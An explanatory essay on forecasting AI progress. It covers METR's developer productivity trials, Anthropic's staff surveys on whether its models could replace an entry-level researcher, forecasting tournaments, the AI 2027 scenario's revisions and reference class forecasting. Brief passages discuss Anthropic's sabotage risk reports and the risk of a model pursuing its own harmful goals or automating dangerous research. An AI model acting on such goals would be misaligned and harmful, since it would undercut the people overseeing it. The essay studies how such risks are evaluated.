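Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Between February and June 2025, they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Because the developers had defined each task before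 the coin flip, extra lines of code or splitting one task into three could not make AI look more productive.

The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
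| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measurement is imprecise because there were so few developers. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but the estimates of 20% or more time saved are still far outside that range.

The measured times came from the developers' own records of time spent on each task, which contradicted their overall impression. They knew how long a task had taken with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes unaided and takes 119 with AI. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must be imagining an unaided time of about 149 minutes. Nobody does the same task with and without AI, so nothing in ordinary work corrects the mistake.

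Like the Waterloo students' predicted thesis dates, the developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well. The correlation was about 0.6 both with AI and without, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long.

Screen recordings suggest why AI might have felt faster than it was. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and they may have taken this to mean they were working faster, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

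They also warned against applying the slowdown to other settings. A developer who knows a project well has less to gain from AI than a newcomer, and the models in the trial are long out of date. The trial is better evidence about self-assessment, because the developers had spent many hours with the tools and still misjudged their effect. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the result had made them less confident in their own sense of being faster.

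### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to reduce task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

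A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems affected the results. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran AI agents often did something else while they waited, which made it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis,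 made deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and people and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

Workers report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers. Angels Den, a site for start-up investors, reports that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, and that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

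Both estimates could be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of spending a day on it by hand, but would probably not have made the chart at all without AI. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A planner who divides the old schedule by three would be counting all of that extra work as time saved on the original project.

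Few people now doubt that AI speeds up software work overall, but the size of the gain is less certain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the company's Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output. The Decoder reported that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's research on overestimation. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

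### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross this threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own harmful goals.

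Anthropic had ruled this out by giving each model a set of short research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly do the whole job. By November 2025 its models were passing most of them. Passing does not show that a model can manage a vague project for several weeks, so Anthropic relied more on the opinions of its staff, which it published in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The table compares the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025), Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) and the later Mythos Preview.

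| Model | Staff asked | Question | First answers | Follow-up | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | No yes answers | None reported | 0 of 7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | The same | No yes answers, though 2 called it a near-complete replacement | None reported | 0 of 18 |
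| Opus 4.6 | 16, including infrastructure and maintenance staff | Is it more likely than not that three months of better tooling would make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | 2 said it already was, 3 said it was likely | Anthropic contacted all 5 | 0 of 16 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | Is it a drop-in replacement already, or might it be after three months of better tooling? | 1 said it already was, 4 gave it a 50% chance | None | 1 and 4 of 18 |

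Staff opinion changed suddenly with Mythos Preview according to the reported results, but one model earlier according to the first answers. Five of 16 people (31%) thought Opus 4.6 was or would soon be a replacement, and five of 18 (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance, although it was a much stronger model. The wording and the choice of staff varied too much for either comparison to mean much.

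The productivity estimates in the same surveys are just as hard to compare. The average reported gain fell from 220% with Opus 4.5 to 152% with Opus 4.6, probably because Anthropic had stopped recruiting mainly heavy users. Individual estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may be real, since people do different work, but METR's trial gives reason to doubt that everyone estimated their own gain accurately.

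### If four of sixteen say yes

For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance to conclude that a model was below the threshold if fewer than half of the staff thought it could automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could easily meet these conditions and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that alone would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that they were right. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but based this partly on earlier models and on METR's tests.

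Suppose that four of 16 people say yes. Under a majority rule this counts as a no, just as zero or seven would. But the answers to the Opus 4.6 question also give a range for the average probability, because "yes" meant a probability above 50% and "no" meant one below it. The average across the 16 people must be between 12.5% (four people at 50% and twelve at zero) and 62.5% (four at 100% and twelve at 50%). If the four put the probability at 70% and the others put it at 10%, the average is 25%. Most people would take even a burdensome precaution against a serious danger with a 25% probability.

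An average of opinions can also mislead, because some people will say yes to almost any impressive model. How much weight a planner should give the four answers depends on how often staff would say yes if the model could do the job, and how often they would say yes if it could not. In the table, the planner starts with an estimate of a 10% chance that the model can do the job.

| Chance that each person says yes if the model can do the job | Chance that each says yes if it cannot | Planner's estimate after 4 yes and 12 no |
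|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | About 1% |
| 40% | 10% | About 18% |

In the first row, each yes multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1) and each no multiplies them by 0.44 (0.4/0.9), so the twelve no answers outweigh the four yes answers. In the second row, only 40% of the staff would say yes even if the model were capable, perhaps because most of them have not yet learned to use it well. A no is then weaker evidence against the capability, so the four yes answers outweigh the twelve no answers and nearly double the planner's estimate. Anthropic has no record of correct answers that it could use to calculate either rate. The calculation also assumes that people make up their minds independently, which is unlikely among colleagues.

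All 16 people could be right. Anthropic asked each of them whether the model could replace a junior researcher in their own field, and it might be able to in four fields but not in the other twelve. This is the best defence of a majority rule, because Anthropic said that a model over the threshold should get many yes answers across most or all fields. But someone planning next year's hiring or safeguards would still want to know that AI could do a quarter of the junior jobs.

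### Questioning only the people who said yes

Anthropic had good reason to talk to the five people who said yes about Opus 4.6, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely improved their own productivity. After the conversations, Anthropic reported that all five had either judged the model against a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

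But checking only the yes answers can only lower the count. Suppose that one in four of the people who said yes, and one in four of those who said no, misread the question and will change their answer when asked about it. If four people said yes and twelve said no, a company that questions only the four will end up with three yes answers. If it questions all sixteen, one yes will become a no and three no answers will become yes, for a total of six.

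METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic followed up selectively, but it is less clear that this changed the result. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. But it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, and it rated the problem as minor, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Several of the five misunderstood a question that probably confused some of the other eleven as well, and Anthropic did not report checking their answers.

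One of the five never directly answered the follow-up. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question.

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A yes from the staff would therefore have required little more than Anthropic had already agreed to do, so it had less to gain from a unanimous no.

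### METR's review and what Anthropic changed

The survey was also the main evidence for Anthropic's claim, in its February 2026 risk report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

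METR's main complaint about the questionnaire was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had really ticked that box, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%, far too wide a range to support "very low". The wording may also have steered people towards a no, because the key question appeared in a table about abilities that a replacement would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

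METR cited its 2025 trial in doubting that staff could give calibrated answers at all about AI's effect on their work. But the developers in that trial overrated AI, which makes it an awkward precedent for this criticism. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought. However, they also had to predict how much three months of better tooling would add to a model that some of them had barely used, and they could easily have guessed too low. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the company's standard tooling and 427 times faster with an experimental version.

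METR also argued that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto its publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR published two versions of the review, the second of which assumed that Anthropic would correct its own report to mention the missing answer and to say that the question had allowed only for "modest" improvements in tooling.

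For the Mythos Preview survey, Anthropic instead published the yes answers without following them up, though it said it suspected that follow-up conversations would have reduced their number. It called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being such a replacement, and he thought they did not.

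By then the survey mattered less to the decision. Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold, which a model would reach by replacing all of the company's researchers or by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short, mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company was less confident in this decision than it had been for any earlier model. It also estimated that a fourfold gain in individual output would less than double the pace of research, because testing new ideas still takes computing power.

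Anthropic did acknowledge a similar bias in another check. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff said it had made major research discoveries on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. Anthropic noted that it had investigated only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions staff had underrated. In August 2026 the company again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

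METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, surveying more of them with neutral wording, and reporting how long each had used the model. Greenblatt wanted everyone surveyed to have used it for more than a week or two. A company could go further and randomly assign its own staff's tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, but it would have to persuade staff to do half of those tasks without AI.

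## How outside forecasters did on AI progress

The programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI was already helping them. Outside forecasters, including some with outstanding records on other subjects, have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, and the best-known forecast of very fast AI progress predicted more progress in its first year than occurred.

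### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. They answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that occurred.

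| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

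The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. A planner therefore can't fix such forecasts by moving every date in the same direction. One plausible reason for the difference is that an AI laboratory can beat a test score by training another model, while cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on companies finishing large plants, so the climate errors resemble missed delivery forecasts.

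Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that trend lines are more accurate than people on AI in particular.

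The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the middle of a field and the top sixth. The median probably also beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak. It showed no advantage over extrapolating the trend. A company can ask a dozen people separately and compare their median with a trend line with very little effort.

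The forecasters who were most and least accurate on the short-term questions gave similar estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so nobody can yet use the tournament to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Scoring a surprise

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

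The superforecasters put the chance of an AI system reaching the gold standard at the Olympiad at 2.3%. One did, so their forecast gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. If no system had reached it, the same forecast would have scored 0.0005. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.835.

Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the true probability is q but states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the first is zero only when p equals q. An executive who privately gives a launch date a 40% chance but announces 90% should expect to score 0.25 worse than if they had announced 40%.

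One very bad score does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 30 unrelated events has about an even chance of seeing at least one happen. The four AI results together are stronger evidence, because the superforecasters had given each a probability of about 20% or less. If the forecasters were well calibrated and the results were independent, all four would happen about once in 600 times. But the same improvement in language models was behind several of the results. If the four always happened together, the chance would be as high as one in five, so the actual chance is somewhere between the two.

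The Brier score also gives little weight to a difference that matters to a safety team, since a danger with a 9% chance may be worth preparing for when one with a 2% chance is not. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their scores after the event differ by only 0.12. On the logarithmic measure used earlier for Dario Amodei's forecast about code, the experts lead by 1.9 bits.

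### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they were much more bullish about AI than most people. Epoch AI helped compare their median forecasts with the outcomes.

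| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 72% with a new model | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% with a new model | 40% | 41% |
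| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those from the tournament. But the benchmark forecasters predicted only one year ahead and had chosen to take part because they followed AI, so it's hard to say which advantage mattered more. They still underestimated Cybench by 20 points. Judging by the explanations some of them wrote, they did not extrapolate the trend, and they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

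The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many people expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. These enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

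As in the tournament, people's long-run views were only weakly related to how accurately they forecast the next year. Those who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### The expert panel and the events of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel repeatedly to track how people's views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

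Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

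In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, here meaning the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

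The median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed task length doubling about every seven months. Recent models have exceeded that pace, but even at that pace the record would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in a little under ten months (7 × log₂(8/3.1)) and reach eight hours in early 2027.

Extrapolating from past trends can also underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a recent acceleration. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" because METR had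 already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. This also made the trend hard to extend. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

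The panel's caution may therefore look better when judged by ordinary work. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart suggested. An expert who expected slow progress on METR's tests was wrong, but a company that used the test trend to decide how many engineers it needed could overestimate how quickly agents would improve at its own work.

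### A mathematical proof and a two-year wait

The panel also forecast progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

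Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* recounts that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof came four years before the forecast's 2030 deadline. The typical panellist had given such a result a one-in-five chance by then.

Panellists who gave low probabilities may still get good scores. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The proof must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. A proof from November 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028, so the panel's question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve as no. The Clay Institute took seven years after publication to recognise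 the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the problem solved earlier. If recognition took that long again, even the question about 2030 would resolve as no.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed the waiting period and gave 2027 a 2% chance. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had suggested in early 2025 that a solution might be 18 months away. Mayland suspected that the waiting period had lowered other people's forecasts. If so, a company that read the 20% median as a forecast of capability alone would have misunderstood it, because it also depended on how quickly a prize committee would act. The company would have learned more by asking when an AI system would produce a complete proof that a computer could check.

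Experts have also brought forward their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey published in 2018, whose median date was 2061, with one from 2023, whose median was 2047. The change could be a response to evidence, or it could reflect an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date fits that habit because it was 24 years away in 2023, but 2061 was more than 40 years away in 2018, so the habit cannot explain both dates.

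### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI agents become good enough at coding in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives by early 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the following years were unusually accurate.

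The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means that reality kept up and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

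The 0.65 depends on the group's choice to average by category. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Both are higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. METR's time horizon is even harder to grade, because it moved at 1.04 times the pace of the group's underlying model but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

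Dividing the time since publication by the pace of progress converts that pace into a date. In the scenario, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it shifted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

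The authors have since moved their dates later, then earlier. By January 2026 they expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They consider this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

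Two of Kokotajlo's changes were especially important. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four, which shortens ten doublings by 15 months. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also decided that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂3), or another six months. The group's full model is more complicated, but its dates, like those for self-driving cars, depend heavily on the doubling time.

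The scenario looked more accurate by November 2026. It had AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of the year, a prediction the AI Futures Project had graded in early 2026 as running behind. METR later arrived at the same figure for how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, though its range was about 1.3 to 3 and the two measures aren't quite the same. But a company that had taken 0.65 as a permanent discount on the scenario would have expected a smaller effect. The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report with a new, earlier set of dates, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

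Forecasters who respond to evidence should be expected to move their dates both earlier and later, even though this can look like indecision. If a forecaster can predict that the next revision will be to an earlier date, they should already have made it. By that standard, Cotra's "again" is a worse sign than the changes to AI 2027. Elon Musk's self-driving dates have the same problem in the other direction, since he has repeatedly had to replace them with later ones.

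### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can express uncertainty by giving a range, but many people give ranges that are too narrow. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each answer, he wanted a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

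The 2027 answers are not yet known, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could already show that many people would be wrong. Suppose that four of ten people answer 60 to 75%, another four answer 80 to 92%, and two answer 95 to 99%. These three ranges do not overlap, so at most four of the ten people can be right. On the actual programming question, no possible result falls inside more than half of the ranges people gave, so at least half of them will be wrong, although anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering 0 to 100%.

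A single surprise might make even well-calibrated people all wrong on one question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought AI was a fad. His readers volunteered, so they are not a random sample of forecasters, but a planner would often consult the same sort of interested, well-informed people.

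Murphy and colleagues found that the uncertainty individual experts expressed accounted for 49% of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%. Variation is measured in squared units, so a typical expert's own range would be about √0.49, or 70%, as wide as one that also includes the disagreement. A company that consults only one respected adviser therefore gets a range that is too narrow, even if the adviser is candid about being unsure.

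### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported that the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points in the spring and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

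The best human forecasters still have an edge as individuals, with four of the ten professionals finishing above every bot. The quality of a crowd also matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Taking a median is useful when most of the forecasters are competent, but it does not make a group of mostly weak forecasters accurate.

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison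 in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it reports that AI models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that a system that follows betting markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads were almost gone in the two most recent contests.

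A company can now get competent outside forecasts from bots on hundreds of questions for very little money. Forecasting contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about how well bots predict milestones several years away. A bot that reads the news also can't account for a test engineer needing six weeks when the schedule allows two, unless somebody gives it a document containing that information.

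### What slow forecasts cost

An organisation that expects slow progress may start work on safeguards too late. Suppose a company thinks a dangerous ability is 24 months away and needs nine months to build protection against it, so it can wait until month 15 to begin. If the ability arrives in month 12, the company will have nothing ready and must either hold back a finished model for nine months or release it unprotected.

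Forecasters made this kind of error about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which the median respondent in the AI Digest survey had given a 30% chance. A model qualified for the higher rating if it could meaningfully help somebody with only basic training in a relevant field, and many respondents had doubted that models would soon be able to do that. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in another study had also drastically underestimated this ability.

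A 30% forecast would have justified preparing early, even though it meant the event probably wouldn't happen. If safeguards cost $2 million and being caught without them costs $20 million, building them is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 2/20, or 10%. The threshold is lower if the company will eventually need the safeguards anyway, because preparing early then only means spending the money sooner. A company relying on the 2.3% that superforecasters gave the Olympiad result would have waited and been unprepared when it happened.

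Planning only for fast progress is also risky. A manufacturer that built a factory around hydrogen at $3.50 a kilogram would be paying more than twice that. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

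## Reference class forecasting and the Edinburgh tram

Forecasters outside a company can estimate when some AI system will pass a test, but they know little about how long that company's engineers will take to finish a product. Reference class forecasting answers such questions using the records of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's advice to take an outside view, and the British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. That October, consultants used it to warn that a tram line planned for Edinburgh would probably cost more than its promoters said. The promoters kept their own method, and the trams opened three years late.

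### Three steps and ten projects

The planner chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how far each one overran, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner doesn't need to predict what will go wrong, because the past overruns already include delays from surprises that nobody could have listed in advance. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 projects, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic.

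Suppose the bookkeeping company from the first section is planning a payroll agent, and its engineers expect to finish it in 20 weeks. They look up ten similar products and sort them by how late each one was.

| Past project | Planned weeks | Actual weeks | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| 4 | 20 | 23 | 15% |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 25% |
| 6 | 10 | 14 | 40% |
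| 7 | 24 | 36 | 50% |
| 8 | 15 | 27 | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | 22 | 120% |
| 10 | 12 | 42 | 250% |

Five of the ten needed at most 25% more time than planned, so the payroll agent has roughly an even chance of being ready in 25 weeks. Eight needed at most 80% more, so it has about an 80% chance of being ready in 36 weeks. Only two of the ten finished in the time planned, which for the payroll agent is the engineers' estimate of 20 weeks.

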